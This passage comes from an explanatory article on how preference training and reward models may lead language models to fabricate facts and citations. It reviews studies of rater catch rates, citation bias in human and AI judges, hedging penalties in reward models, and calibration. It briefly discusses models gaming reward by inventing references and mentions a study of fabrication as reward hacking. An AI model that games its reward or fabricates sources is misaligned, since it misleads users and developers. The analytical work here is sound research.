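The last column is roughly the share of errors that crowdworkers caught, assuming that everything they reported was really an error, which is doubtful. In the earlier experiment, crowdworkers marked answers to a different prompt as less factual, even though a mismatch with the prompt doesn't make a statement false. They seem to have decided that these answers were bad and then assumed they contained errors. The true catch rates are therefore probably lower.

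Even 21% is too low for abstaining to be the better strategy in the earlier illustration, which required raters to catch more than a third of falsehoods. These crowdworkers were also looking for errors, and raters who only have to say which answer they prefer presumably notice fewer.

The effect of tone is less certain than the overall gap between crowdworkers and researchers. If the 300 checked answers were spread evenly over the five instructions, each of the researchers' percentages is based on about 60 answers, and the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is only two or three answers. The researchers also knew what they were testing, and they acknowledge that their labels aren't strictly unbiased.

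The instructions changed the content of answers as well as their tone. When asked how to make sloe gin, Command 52B under the cautious instruction replied that it didn't know much about sloe gin and explained how to make regular gin instead. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. Crowdworkers' quality ratings correlated strongly (0.68) with how assertive an answer seemed, but this is hard to interpret because they may have liked the content of the assertive answers rather than their tone.

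Steyvers and colleagues found a similar problem with explanations whose tone was unaltered. Participants scored between 0.59 and 0.60 at telling right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance, while the models' own probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on the same questions. The probabilities contained useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but very little of it reached the reader.

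### Expertise, time and access to sources

Access to sources doesn't seem to be enough for raters to catch factual errors. Hosking and colleagues told crowdworkers to use Wikipedia or Google to check facts, but the workers still reported only about a fifth as many factual errors as the researchers found. They may not have had time to check carefully. The job paid £0.60 for each pair of answers, and median earnings across the experiments were above £13 an hour. At that rate, a worker would have spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven types of error.

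It's unclear how much raters would benefit from more time. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) reports an experiment in which people judged whether claims were true, some with help from retrieved passages or a model's explanations. The correlation between accuracy and time spent was only 0.099. People who had only a model's explanation were less accurate when they took longer, with a correlation of −0.539. But people probably spend longer on claims they find difficult, which would hide any benefit of extra time. A better test would assign time limits at random. Participants also had little sense of when they were wrong, since their average confidence in wrong judgements was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

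The evidence on expertise is thin as well. Steyvers and colleagues asked participants how well they would do on similar questions in each subject. When judging answers from GPT-3.5, those who expected to get more than half right scored 0.600 at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the rest scored 0.579, a difference too small to count as evidence of an effect. But people who expect to pass a high school physics quiz aren't necessarily experts in physics, and few of these participants knew much that the model didn't. When they overruled the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

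The best sign that careful checking helps is the gap between the checks Hosking and colleagues did themselves and the ones their crowdworkers did. The researchers probably had more skill, time and motivation, so the comparison can't show which made the difference.

The answer probably depends on the detail. A lawyer judging *Varghese* from memory may do little better than a crowdworker, and a legal database helps only if the lawyer checks it. The opposing firm in the dog custody case presumably had both legal training and access to a database.

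## How raters and AI judges respond to citations

Citations should make a rater's job easier, but only if the rater opens the sources. A rater has to read a real page to discover that it doesn't support the claim, but only has to look for a source to discover that it doesn't exist, as with *Varghese*. Most of the evidence about raters concerns citations to real pages.

In 2021, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 to search the web and quote what it found, so that raters could judge its answers without doing their own research. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) warned in *WebGPT* that a model trained on raters' choices might pick sources that raters find convincing, even if those sources don't fairly reflect the evidence.

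GopherCite, a DeepMind model from the following year, had to copy its quotations word for word from a retrieved document, so it couldn't invent them. But *Teaching Language Models to Support Answers with Verified Quotes* (Menick, Trebacz et al., 2022) points out that a claim can be false even when a real quotation supports it. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the advertising slogan as evidence.

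In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023), human judges checked answers from four commercial AI search engines. They found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and that 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they came with. The engines whose answers people found more useful tended to have less accurate citations. It's hard to know why from only four engines, but one possible reason is that an engine that copies its sources closely might cite them accurately and still answer the question badly.

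### Votes from the public

A much larger dataset comes from Search Arena, a website where a user asks a question, two anonymous models with web search answer it, and the user votes for one. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, released 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes from seven weeks of the site's operation. To find out which features of an answer win votes, they extended the Bradley-Terry formula:

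$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(s_A - s_B + \gamma z)$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the overall strengths of the models that wrote the two answers, and $z$ is the normalised difference between the answers in some feature, such as the number of citations. The coefficient $\gamma$ measures how strongly the feature is associated with winning, after controlling for model strength. Without that control, a strong model that cited a lot would make citations look popular even if raters preferred its answers for other reasons.

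For the number of citations, $\gamma$ was 0.209, so if two models are equally strong, an answer that leads by one unit on the normalised scale should win about 55% of the time.

More worryingly, users seemed to reward irrelevant citations about as much as supporting ones. Miroyan and colleagues sampled roughly 100 conversations from each of eight categories of question, downloaded the cited pages and ended up with 780 conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, split each answer into claims and their citations, then labelled each cited page as supporting the claim, contradicting it or being irrelevant to it. Human experts checked a subset of the output. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. Contradicting citations had no significant effect, though the sample may have contained too few of them to detect one.

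There are several reasons to be cautious about this result:

- If Gemini often confused supporting pages with irrelevant ones, the two coefficients would come out similar even if users could tell the difference.
- Some "irrelevant" pages were on a related topic, or the answer had drawn an inference that went slightly beyond them. Users might reasonably value a page like that.
- Length had a coefficient of 0.334, and longer answers have room for more citations of every kind.
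- A question with plenty of good material online may lead to an answer that is both better and more heavily cited.

Miroyan and colleagues describe their analysis as purely correlational and call for controlled experiments. They also excluded samples whose pages they couldn't retrieve, so the analysis can't show how users respond to invented web addresses.

In a separate test, users of a general chat site compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search, and the version with search showed no inline citations. Users still preferred that version for factual questions. Visible citations therefore can't be the only reason people like answers based on a search, but this test can't show whether users preferred them for their accuracy or merely for their specific detail.

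Accuracy on short factual questions seems to explain little about which models won. GPT-4o mini with search answered 91.2% of a sample from the SimpleQA benchmark correctly and won 29.3% of its Search Arena votes, while Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 90.6% correctly and won 66.7%. But only about a fifth of the questions on Search Arena were factual lookups, so users had plenty of other reasons to prefer Gemini.

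### Votes from researchers

Researchers responded differently on SciArena, a similar site for questions about scientific literature. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (*SciArena*, 2025) recruited 102 researchers for the first stage of data collection, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications, and gave them an hour of training. The site retrieved up to 30 passages from papers for each question and gave both models the same passages. OpenAI's o4-mini labelled the citations for a random 3,000 votes, and Zhao and colleagues grouped the irrelevant citations with the contradicting ones.

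| Coefficient | Miroyan and colleagues (public) | Zhao and colleagues (researchers) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154 (with contradicting) |
| Contradicting citations | not significant | −0.154 (with irrelevant) |
| Answer length | 0.334 | 0.141 |

The researchers rewarded supporting citations and penalised the rest, which is roughly what a developer would want from raters. But because irrelevant and contradicting citations were grouped together, we can't tell how the researchers felt about irrelevant ones alone. They might have strongly disliked contradicting citations and barely minded irrelevant ones.

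The experts may not have opened the sources either. A model that misreads a paper will probably cite it wrongly and give a worse answer, so an expert can dislike the answer without checking the citation. Zhao and colleagues examined 100 poor answers and found that conflict with the cited papers was one of the five most common failures. Others were a lack of detail and misunderstood terminology, which an expert could notice without opening the sources.

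These results don't establish that experts are better than the public at spotting bad citations, because the sites also differ in their questions and sources. Search Arena's models could cite anything on the open web, from Wikipedia to TikTok, while SciArena's could only choose among passages from papers that a retrieval system had already selected as relevant. Isolating the effect of expertise would require showing the same answers to both groups.

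Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 SciArena comparisons and found that researchers preferred fewer citations. This looks like a contradiction of Zhao and colleagues' small positive coefficient, but Hou and colleagues' regression also included the variety of an answer's sources, which they measured as

$$-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the answer's citations that go to source $i$. An answer that cites four papers once each scores 2. So does an answer that cites the same four papers twice each, although it has eight citations instead of four. If variety stays the same, extra citations are largely repeats, so the finding may mean only that researchers dislike seeing the same papers cited again and again.

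Their regression estimates an average effect for each feature but lets baselines and effects vary between groups, such as subjects, types of question and pairs of models. It also adjusts for the length of the answers and for their unique content, meaning how much of each answer's content the other lacks. A one-standard-deviation lead in variety raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, while the same lead in the number of citations lowered it by 3.5 points. Both effects are small, and the same lead in unique content raised the chance by 4.2 points.

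Hou and colleagues found larger effects in 169 comparisons from ResearchQA, another collection of scientific questions, judged by raters from a pool of 31 PhD-level annotators. Variety raised an answer's chance of winning by 11.7 points, and the number of citations lowered it by 6.5. The chance of winning also fell by 10.1 points with a one-standard-deviation increase in mismatches, meaning numbered citations with no entry in the reference list or entries that the text never cited.

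This suggests that experts do penalise sloppy referencing. However, all 169 comparisons were between the same two models, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the regression didn't adjust for which of them wrote an answer. If one model had more mismatches and was also worse in other ways, the regression would attribute some of the effect of its other faults to the mismatches. Raters could also penalise every mismatch and still miss an invented reference with plausible authors, a title and a year, because it has no visible flaw like a missing entry.

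Raters can judge citations fairly consistently when that is their main task. In *CiteEval*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) gave professional annotators ten retrieved passages per question. For each statement in an answer, the annotators identified where it came from, proposed corrections to its citations and then rated the citations from 1 to 5. Their agreement on the ratings was 0.774, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

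The annotators gave the top rating to 62.0% of statements and the bottom rating to 10.3%. They also recorded problems that a simple label of "supporting" or "irrelevant" would miss, such as sources that lacked credibility. Xu and colleagues give the example of an answer that cites a science fiction film script for the concept of inertia. The script supports the claim, but a physics textbook would be a better source. Raters doing ordinary preference labelling have no comparable procedure to follow.

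### How AI judges treat sources they can't open

AI judges often have even less to go on, because many of them see only the text of the answers. Hou and colleagues gave the SciArena comparisons to four open models without web access. Three were general chat models, and the fourth, Skywork, was a model that its developers had trained specifically to compare answers. The table shows the change in an answer's chance of winning, in percentage points, for a one-standard-deviation lead in each feature:

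| Hou and colleagues, SciArena data | Variety of sources | Number of citations | Unique content |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Researchers | +1.8 | −3.5 | +4.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +7.5 | −2.1 | +11.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +5.2 | no clear effect | +13.5 |
| Qwen3 30B | +6.2 | no clear effect | +18.0 |
| Skywork Critic 70B | +7.0 | −12.8 | +9.2 |

All four judges favoured varied sources more strongly than the researchers did, though they couldn't open any of them. On the ResearchQA comparisons, the judges did not penalise mismatched reference lists to a degree comparable with people. If a developer used these judges to label training data, the labels might reward citing many different sources more than human experts' labels would, and they would penalise an incomplete reference list less.

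The judges' preferences also differ so much that results for one judge may not hold for another. Even the most accurate judge that Zhao and colleagues tested, OpenAI's o3, picked the answer that researchers had preferred only 65.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a separate check, a second expert agreed with the first 82% of the time.

### Adding fake references to an answer

A more direct way to test a judge is to change only the references. Researchers call the tendency to trust an answer because it invokes an authority "authority bias". Chen and colleagues (2024) reported this bias in AI judges, which took references as a sign of quality whether or not they were relevant or useful, according to the summary in *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024). *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) proposed a simple test that adds a fake citation to the worse of two answers. The citation doesn't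 improve the answer, so an unbiased judge should still reject it.

*Style Outweighs Substance* found that adding real references to answers didn't sway GPT-4o mini as a judge, whether they were appended or spread through the text in the style of an academic paper. In many cases, the judge called the references "unnecessary" and lowered the score because of them. This is evidence against the idea that any reference raises an answer's score. But these references were padding, which a judge can recognise from the text alone. The judge would not have that reason to mark down an invented court case that directly answers the user's question.

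*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) describes a tougher test. A model adds one or two fake citations, such as a nonexistent Stanford study in *Nature*, to a wrong answer without changing its main claim. The researchers also make the correct answer casual, hedged or unformatted. This is a good test of whether a judge can resist several biases at once, but it doesn't isolate the effect of fake citations. A judge may pick the wrong answer because the correct one is hedged, for example.

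Hou and colleagues took the opposite approach and damaged the references in one answer from each ResearchQA pair. They left the answer's text as it was and changed only the reference list, in one of four ways:

- They replaced each publication year with a year in the future.
- They replaced each year with a random wrong year in the past.
- They shuffled the words within each title.
- They swapped the web addresses, so that titles and links no longer matched.

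Each of the first three changes made all four judges less likely to choose an answer, by 5.9 to 20.1 percentage points, so reference lists do affect their choices. Swapping the links reduced that likelihood by just 2.0 to 4.0 points, and the drop was significant for only two judges.

Every judge penalised random past years more than future ones, even though a paper cannot come from the future. If the judges were checking whether references were plausible, they should have penalised future years more. Random past years may have made the sources look out of date rather than wrong. The penalty for shuffled titles is easier to explain, because a jumbled title is bad English. Neither result shows that a judge would catch an invented reference with a fluent title and a recent date.

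Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, varied whether a claim was true and whether its citation was real. Across 220,564 prompts and seven models, adding a citation, real or fabricated, increased hallucination rates. The increase was largest, at 3 to 22 percentage points, when a fabricated citation accompanied a true claim. If an error on a true claim means rejecting it, then in those cases the fake citations made models too suspicious rather than fooling them. The supposed journal's prestige made almost no difference, and legal claims were comparatively unaffected. The study tested how models handle single claims, so it doesn't directly show which of two answers a judge would prefer.

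### Asking a model whether a reference exists

Explicitly asking AI judges to check references may not make them reliable. *GhostCite* (2026) gave 13 models a list of 100 references, half of them valid, and asked which were valid. The models could search the web and reason step by step, but their average accuracy was 38%, lower than the 50% a model would have scored by answering "valid" every time.

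Baidu's ERNIE was the only model to score above 50%, with 56%. It caught all 50 invalid references but also rejected 88% of the valid ones. Using its judgments as training rewards would barely help distinguish real references from invented ones, and the model being trained would earn the most reward by citing nothing.

Naboulsi got much better results with a more carefully designed system, in which an AI judge reviewed the verdicts of a stricter automatic checker. Compared with human labels, the judge caught 57 of 73 fabricated citations (78.1%). When it overruled the checker and called a citation real, it was right 43 times out of 45. It usually erred by calling a real citation fabricated. In one sample, 12 of the 60 citations it flagged were real.

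That catch rate is far above the one in three that made abstaining worthwhile in the earlier illustration, although that illustration assumed no false alarms. The system's weakest part was the automatic checker. The judge never examined citations that the checker had passed as real, and only 12 of 20 such citations were real. These results and *GhostCite*'s suggest that an AI judge's ability to detect invented references depends heavily on how developers set up the task. A judge that only picks the better of two answers isn't told to check references and has no tools for checking them.

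### How often references don't exist

In the tests by Topaz and colleagues, fabrication rates varied widely between recent models. In legal writing, *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) found no consistent decline in the share of invented citations across successive GPT models. The newer models also cited more cases per document and chose lesser-known ones, which are harder to verify.

We would expect this if training rewarded long and varied lists of sources, as Hou and colleagues' AI judges would. But newer models may have learned more obscure cases, or may write longer documents for other reasons.

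Other patterns point to gaps in what models know. *GhostCite* found that the share of invented references rose with the supposed year of publication and reached 98.75% for references dated 2025. A model has probably seen few papers from the months just before its training data ends, and none from later. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* describes earlier research that found similar gaps. Mugaanyi and colleagues checked 3,451 citations from four models and found that the models invented more than 80% when the prompt concerned lower-income countries. In economics, GPT-3.5's references became less reliable as the topics became more specialised.

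Preference training could still be part of the explanation. A model that doesn't know recent papers can't give a correct reference from 2025, but that doesn't explain why it invents one instead of abstaining. Counts of invented references in finished chat models can't establish whether preference training contributes.

Naboulsi preregistered a study of whether fake citations are a form of reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the developer wanted. The judge's errors can distort comparisons between stages of training. If later training leads a model to cite more obscure but real papers, a judge that tends to mistake real citations for fabricated ones could make invention appear to increase when it hasn't.

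## What reward models learn about uncertainty

If raters mark down hedges and overlook invented details, a reward model that fits their choices well will score answers the same way. The third link of the argument requires only this. But a reward model can also learn a stronger bias than the raters had, or one they never had.

This can happen because a reward model, unlike a rater, can't look anything up. It can draw only on what its underlying language model has learned, and it has to return a score even when its training didn't cover the subject or no rater judged answers in that format. OpenAssistant's reward model penalizes hedges heavily, which is one sign that scores can differ greatly from raters' choices.

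### The penalty for hedging

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models. Four were recent, including the leader on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, and one was an older model from OpenAssistant. The researchers took questions with known answers from four benchmarks and wrote each answer both as "The answer is X" and as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X." A reward model that can do the task should score a plain correct answer highest, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and a plain wrong one lowest.

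None of the five did. These are their results, averaged over the four benchmarks with equal weight:

| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer beats plain wrong answer | Hedged correct answer beats plain wrong answer |
|---|---:|---:|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 34% | 40% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 5% | 28% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 13% | 53% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 26% | 52% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 5% | 46% |

The one exception within these averages was AllenAI's model on PlausibleQA, a benchmark with especially plausible wrong answers, where it scored the hedged wrong answer higher 62.6% of the time.

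The first column shows little about the size of the penalty, because a reward model that took just a hundredth of a point off for every hedge would still score 0%. The second column is more worrying, because hedging the correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. The three 8B models ranked the correct answer first about three-quarters of the time when neither answer was hedged, but only about half the time when the correct one was. So the penalty for a hedge is often larger than the difference in score between a right answer and a wrong one.

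The three-in-four figure is also evidence against the argument, since it means these reward models recognise many falsehoods. But the questions came from benchmarks in subjects such as school mathematics and general knowledge, which are well covered in a language model's training text. The reward models would probably do worse on docket numbers.

### Removing the penalty

Fein and colleagues then removed most of the penalty without retraining. A reward model converts an answer into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and computes the score from that. The researchers averaged the hidden states of hedged answers, subtracted the average for plain answers, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction $p$ that roughly represents hedging. For every new answer with hidden state $h$, they removed the part that lies along $p$:

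$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

The average penalty fell from 22.6 points to about zero. Averaged over the five models, hedged wrong answers beat plain wrong ones 60% of the time, up from 17%, and hedged correct answers beat plain wrong ones 66% of the time, up from 44%. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%.

Before the correction, Skywork Llama 8B almost always scored the plain version of a correct answer to MMLU exam questions above the hedged version, even when it had failed to identify that answer as correct. Afterwards, it scored the plain version higher 65.4% of the time when it had identified the correct answer and 33.7% of the time when it hadn't. The corrected scores depended partly on the model's uncertainty, an effect the penalty on hedging had previously hidden.

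A related experiment suggests that developers would have to tune the correction for each model. Fein and colleagues added a label of low, medium or high confidence to correct answers and tested whether the label a reward model scored highest predicted its success on the question. For Skywork Qwen 8B, removing the directions for these labels raised the correlation from 0.182 to 0.386. For Skywork Llama 8B, removing them lowered it from 0.350 to 0.129, apparently because that model's preference for high confidence was linked to real knowledge. Removing them at half strength made almost no difference for the Llama model.

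Fein and colleagues didn't use any of the corrected reward models to train a chat model with reinforcement learning, so it's unknown how much invention the correction would prevent.

### Confidence as a number

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that reward models favor answers that state high confidence, a bias that raters can hardly have taught them directly. The researchers added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to the end of answers, using random numbers from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. When reward models scored two copies of the same answer, they consistently scored the copy with the higher number better, whether the answer was good or bad. When the better answer had the low number and the worse one had the high number, the models chose the worse answer much more often than they did without the numbers.

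Preference datasets rarely contain answers with numerical confidence ratings, so the reward models must have generalised from something else, perhaps verbal hedges or internet text in which 9 out of 10 is a good score and 2 out of 10 is a bad one.

Leng and colleagues also asked models for such ratings before and after preference training. The SFT models' ratings were spread over the scale, while the ratings of models trained with DPO or PPO clustered at the top. (PPO, or proximal policy optimisation, is the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF.)

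They conclude that ordinary PPO made calibration worse, but in their own results for Llama 3 8B, ECE fell in nine of twelve comparisons. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it fell from 0.437 to 0.257 when the model wrote out its reasoning. Accuracy rose from 55% to 74%. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence is accuracy plus ECE, or about 98% before PPO and nearly 100% after, so ECE fell because accuracy rose, not because the model became less confident. For Mistral 7B, ECE mostly changed by less than 0.02.

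### PPO-M and PPO-C

Leng and colleagues propose two corrections. PPO-M changes the reward model:

1. Take answer pairs in which one answer is clearly better, from existing preference datasets.
2. Make two copies of each answer, one with a high confidence number and one with a low one.
3. Fine-tune the reward model to score the high-confidence copy higher when the answer was the preferred one, and the low-confidence copy higher when it was the rejected one.
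4. Run PPO with the new reward model, asking for a confidence rating in some of the prompts.

With $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the third step minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(y_w^{\text{high}}) - r(y_w^{\text{low}})\big) - \log \sigma\big(r(y_l^{\text{low}}) - r(y_l^{\text{high}})\big)$$

PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts the reward during training. It strips the confidence rating from the answer, obtains a score $\hat r$ for what remains, and compares it with a running average of recent scores, $\bar r$. The reward is

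$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

where $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the running average is 0. An answer that scores 1 earns 2 if the model claims full confidence and 0 if it claims none. An answer that scores −1 earns −2 with full confidence and 0 with none.

Both methods reduced ECE. These results are for Llama 3 8B when it answered without writing out its reasoning. AUC is the probability that a random correct answer comes with a higher confidence rating than a random wrong one (0.5 is chance):

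| Leng and colleagues | SFT | PPO | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SciQ, ECE | 0.093 | 0.068 | 0.027 | 0.032 |
| SciQ, AUC | 0.607 | 0.651 | 0.612 | 0.589 |
| CommonsenseQA, ECE | 0.208 | 0.173 | 0.121 | 0.046 |
| CommonsenseQA, AUC | 0.589 | 0.582 | 0.557 | 0.584 |
| TruthfulQA, ECE | 0.461 | 0.425 | 0.399 | 0.349 |
| TruthfulQA, AUC | 0.551 | 0.544 | 0.581 | 0.486 |

In this setting, the models mostly learned to express less confidence in all their answers, which lowers expected calibration error (ECE) in an overconfident model. They didn't reliably learn to express less confidence in wrong answers than in right ones, although AUC, which measures that distinction, improved on some other tests.

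PPO-C's formula may be part of the problem. The reward is linear in the stated confidence $s$, so a model maximizes it by stating full confidence when its expected score is above average and no confidence otherwise. Stating 7 out of 10 is therefore never the best choice for a model that is 70% confident.

A version of PPO-M for DPO did better. When Leng and colleagues applied it to a Mistral 7B model that had already gone through DPO, AUC rose in all twelve comparisons, for example from 0.581 to 0.724 on SciQ. This suggests that preference labels carry some information about which answers are correct and that training can sometimes extract it.

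### Small imbalances in the training data

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, searched the training data for the origin of such biases. They studied five features of answers: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to add the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites so that any quirks of GPT-4o's rewriting would appear in both.

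Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and four reward models scored the same pairs. The reward models' choices differed from the majority human choice 39.4% of the time, and more than half the time for jargon and vagueness. On average, a feature's strength correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's.

All four reward models were trained on Skywork, a public preference dataset. In a sample of 2,500 examples, when only one answer in a pair used list formatting, that answer was preferred 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

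The Bradley-Terry formula helps explain how a 54.4% tilt toward jargon could produce a strong preference. If nothing else were involved, 54.4% would correspond to a score gap of 0.18. Most real answers differ in so many ways that 0.18 hardly matters. But if two versions of an answer differ only in jargon, a bonus of 0.18 decides every comparison, and a study that counts wins will find a unanimous preference. Some of the apparent exaggeration therefore comes from counting wins instead of measuring score gaps.

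Optimisation can still turn a small bonus into a large effect. In the earlier formula for the best solution, a bonus of 0.18 multiplies an answer's relative probability by $e^{0.18/\beta}$. This factor is 1.4 when $\beta$ is 0.5, but more than 30 when $\beta$ is 0.05, Leng and colleagues' initial value for Mistral 7B. These figures are only a rough guide, because real training runs usually stop well short of the best solution and reward models score on different scales.

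Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models favoured vague answers far more than people did, which complicates the argument that preference training rewards invention. They call an answer vague if it makes many general claims instead of a few specific ones. A vague answer about the benefits of exercise might list weight, health and well-being, while a specific one might explain that exercise reduces visceral fat and so lowers the risk of diabetes. The finding fits the claim that answers score well by looking complete, but not the claim that they score well by being specific. A model trained to be vague would have fewer names and numbers to get wrong. However, most of the questions used to test vagueness were about research on language processing, and the preference may not extend to requests for a date or a reference.

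To reduce the reward models' bias toward features such as vagueness, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer. They then fine-tuned the reward models on these pairs, mixed with ordinary ones. The models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average, with the largest drop, 22.8 points, for vagueness. It rose slightly for list formatting and flattery, where the models had been no more biased than people. Scores on RewardBench barely changed.

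This method could increase invention instead of reducing it. The new examples teach a reward model to give vague answers lower scores, but nothing in the procedure checks whether the specific answer is true. A chat model trained with the repaired reward model might replace a safe generality with a made-up figure. Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't test for this.

### Unfamiliar topics

Reward models also have to score claims about unfamiliar subjects. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that reward models default to the scores that claims about unfamiliar subjects received in their training data.

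The researchers trained Llama 2 7B to score answers to quiz questions as 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. They called a question unfamiliar if the base model did badly on it. In one version of the training data, all the answers to unfamiliar questions were correct, and in another they were all wrong. On new unfamiliar questions, the reward model trained on the first version tended towards scores of 1 and the one trained on the second towards 0, whether or not the answer was right. A model that can't tell right answers from wrong ones can still reduce its training error by learning what score such questions usually get.

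Kang and colleagues argue that a reward model does more harm when its scores are too high than when they are too low. They tested this on short biographies and plot summaries, with a reward of +2 for each true claim and −3 for each false one. Under these rewards, a language model should leave out any claim that is less than 60% likely to be true. But if the reward model scores every unfamiliar claim as true, each one earns +2, and the language model does best by adding as many as it can.

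Their standard reward model was trained on GPT-3.5 answers labelled by an automatic fact-checker. Those answers presumably contained many facts that Llama 2 7B hadn't learned, so the reward model was trained to give high scores to claims it had no way to verify. It then vastly overrated answers on unfamiliar topics. The same could happen with any preference data whose answers come from a more knowledgeable model.

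To build what they call a conservative reward model, Kang and colleagues changed the source of the answers:

1. Fine-tune the base model to write biographies or plot summaries.
2. Have it write answers to a set of prompts.
3. Label those answers with the fact-checker.
4. Train a reward model on them, starting from the same base model.

The writer and the reward model now lack information about the same topics. The writer's answers on those topics are mostly wrong, so the reward model learns to give low scores to answers on unfamiliar topics.

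| Share of facts that were true | SFT | Standard reward model | Conservative reward model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Biographies | 47% | 53% | 64% |
| Plot summaries | 45% | 54% | 80% |

When asked about *Sam and Friends*, the SFT model described a small yellow dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy. The model trained with the conservative reward model correctly said that it featured puppets, but wrongly called it a series of short films. This model made about as many true claims as the model trained with the standard reward model but fewer false ones, so a higher share of its claims were true.

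Even the standard reward model improved on SFT, although it overrated answers on unfamiliar topics, which counts against the idea that any reward model with this flaw will increase invention. But both reward models learned from accuracy labels, whereas ordinary preference training uses labels based on what raters liked. If detailed answers on obscure topics usually beat abstentions in the training data, a reward model could learn to score detailed answers highly even on unfamiliar topics. Kang and colleagues didn't test preference labels, and all their results come from one base model.

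### What the repairs leave out

PPO-M and PPO-C need no labels for truth, which saves labelling work, but they also reproduce errors that the raters miss. If a rater preferred the answer that cited *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, PPO-M would train the reward model to favour high confidence in *Varghese*. The conservative reward model uses labels for truth, but on an unfamiliar topic it marks down real and invented details alike.

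The probe method has a similar limit. When Fein and colleagues tried it against sycophancy, they could not reduce agreement with users' wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or making other trade-offs. Hedging is comparatively easy to isolate because it is a matter of wording, whereas whether a user's suggestion is right depends on facts.

In the earlier example of a request for a reference, real and invented references both scored 1 and abstaining scored 0, so training raised inventions from 30% to 53%. If removing the penalty on hedging raised the score for abstaining to 1, all three outcomes would score the same and training wouldn't change their probabilities. Inventions would stay at 30%, and 60% of the references the model supplies would still be fake. Inventions fall below 30% only if the reward model scores real references above invented ones. With $\beta$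 at 0.5, lowering the score for invented references to 0.5 would cut inventions to 14%. Removing the hedging penalty can't create that gap, because it adds no information about which references exist.

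## What training does to a model's confidence

Researchers often cite two plots from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) as evidence that post-training (all training after the base model, including SFT and RLHF) makes models overconfident. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4's confidence matched its accuracy closely before post-training and much less well afterwards. OpenAI published no plot for the model after SFT but before RLHF, so the comparison can't show whether SFT or RLHF caused the change.

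A model that has lost some calibration may still be fairly well calibrated. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that, on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's answers were right 93% of the time when it gave them a probability of about 96%. GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had already found that an RLHF model looked very miscalibrated, and that a simple adjustment largely repaired it. The adjustment, called temperature, raises every probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

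$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

They used $T = 2.5$ for every task. On a question with two options, this lowers a confidence of 95% to 76% and one of 99% to 86%. The ranking of the options stays the same, so the model's top answer does too.

RLHF seems to have exaggerated the model's confidence while leaving most of the information in it intact, because no single temperature could have repaired a model that had become certain of falsehoods at random. But Kadavath and colleagues called their experiment a quick one and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that a temperature can't undo. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) address uneven damage by predicting a separate temperature for each token, and report calibration 10% to 50% better than with earlier methods.

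### Accurate rewards can cause overconfidence

A model can become overconfident even if its reward is accurate and nobody involved likes a confident tone. Suppose that, on some type of question, the model's best guess is right 60% of the time and its second guess is right the other 40%. A calibrated model gives these guesses probabilities of 60% and 40%. If it answers by sampling, it will be right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time, compared with 60% if it always gives its best guess. Rewarding only correctness therefore pushes the probability of the best guess towards 100%.

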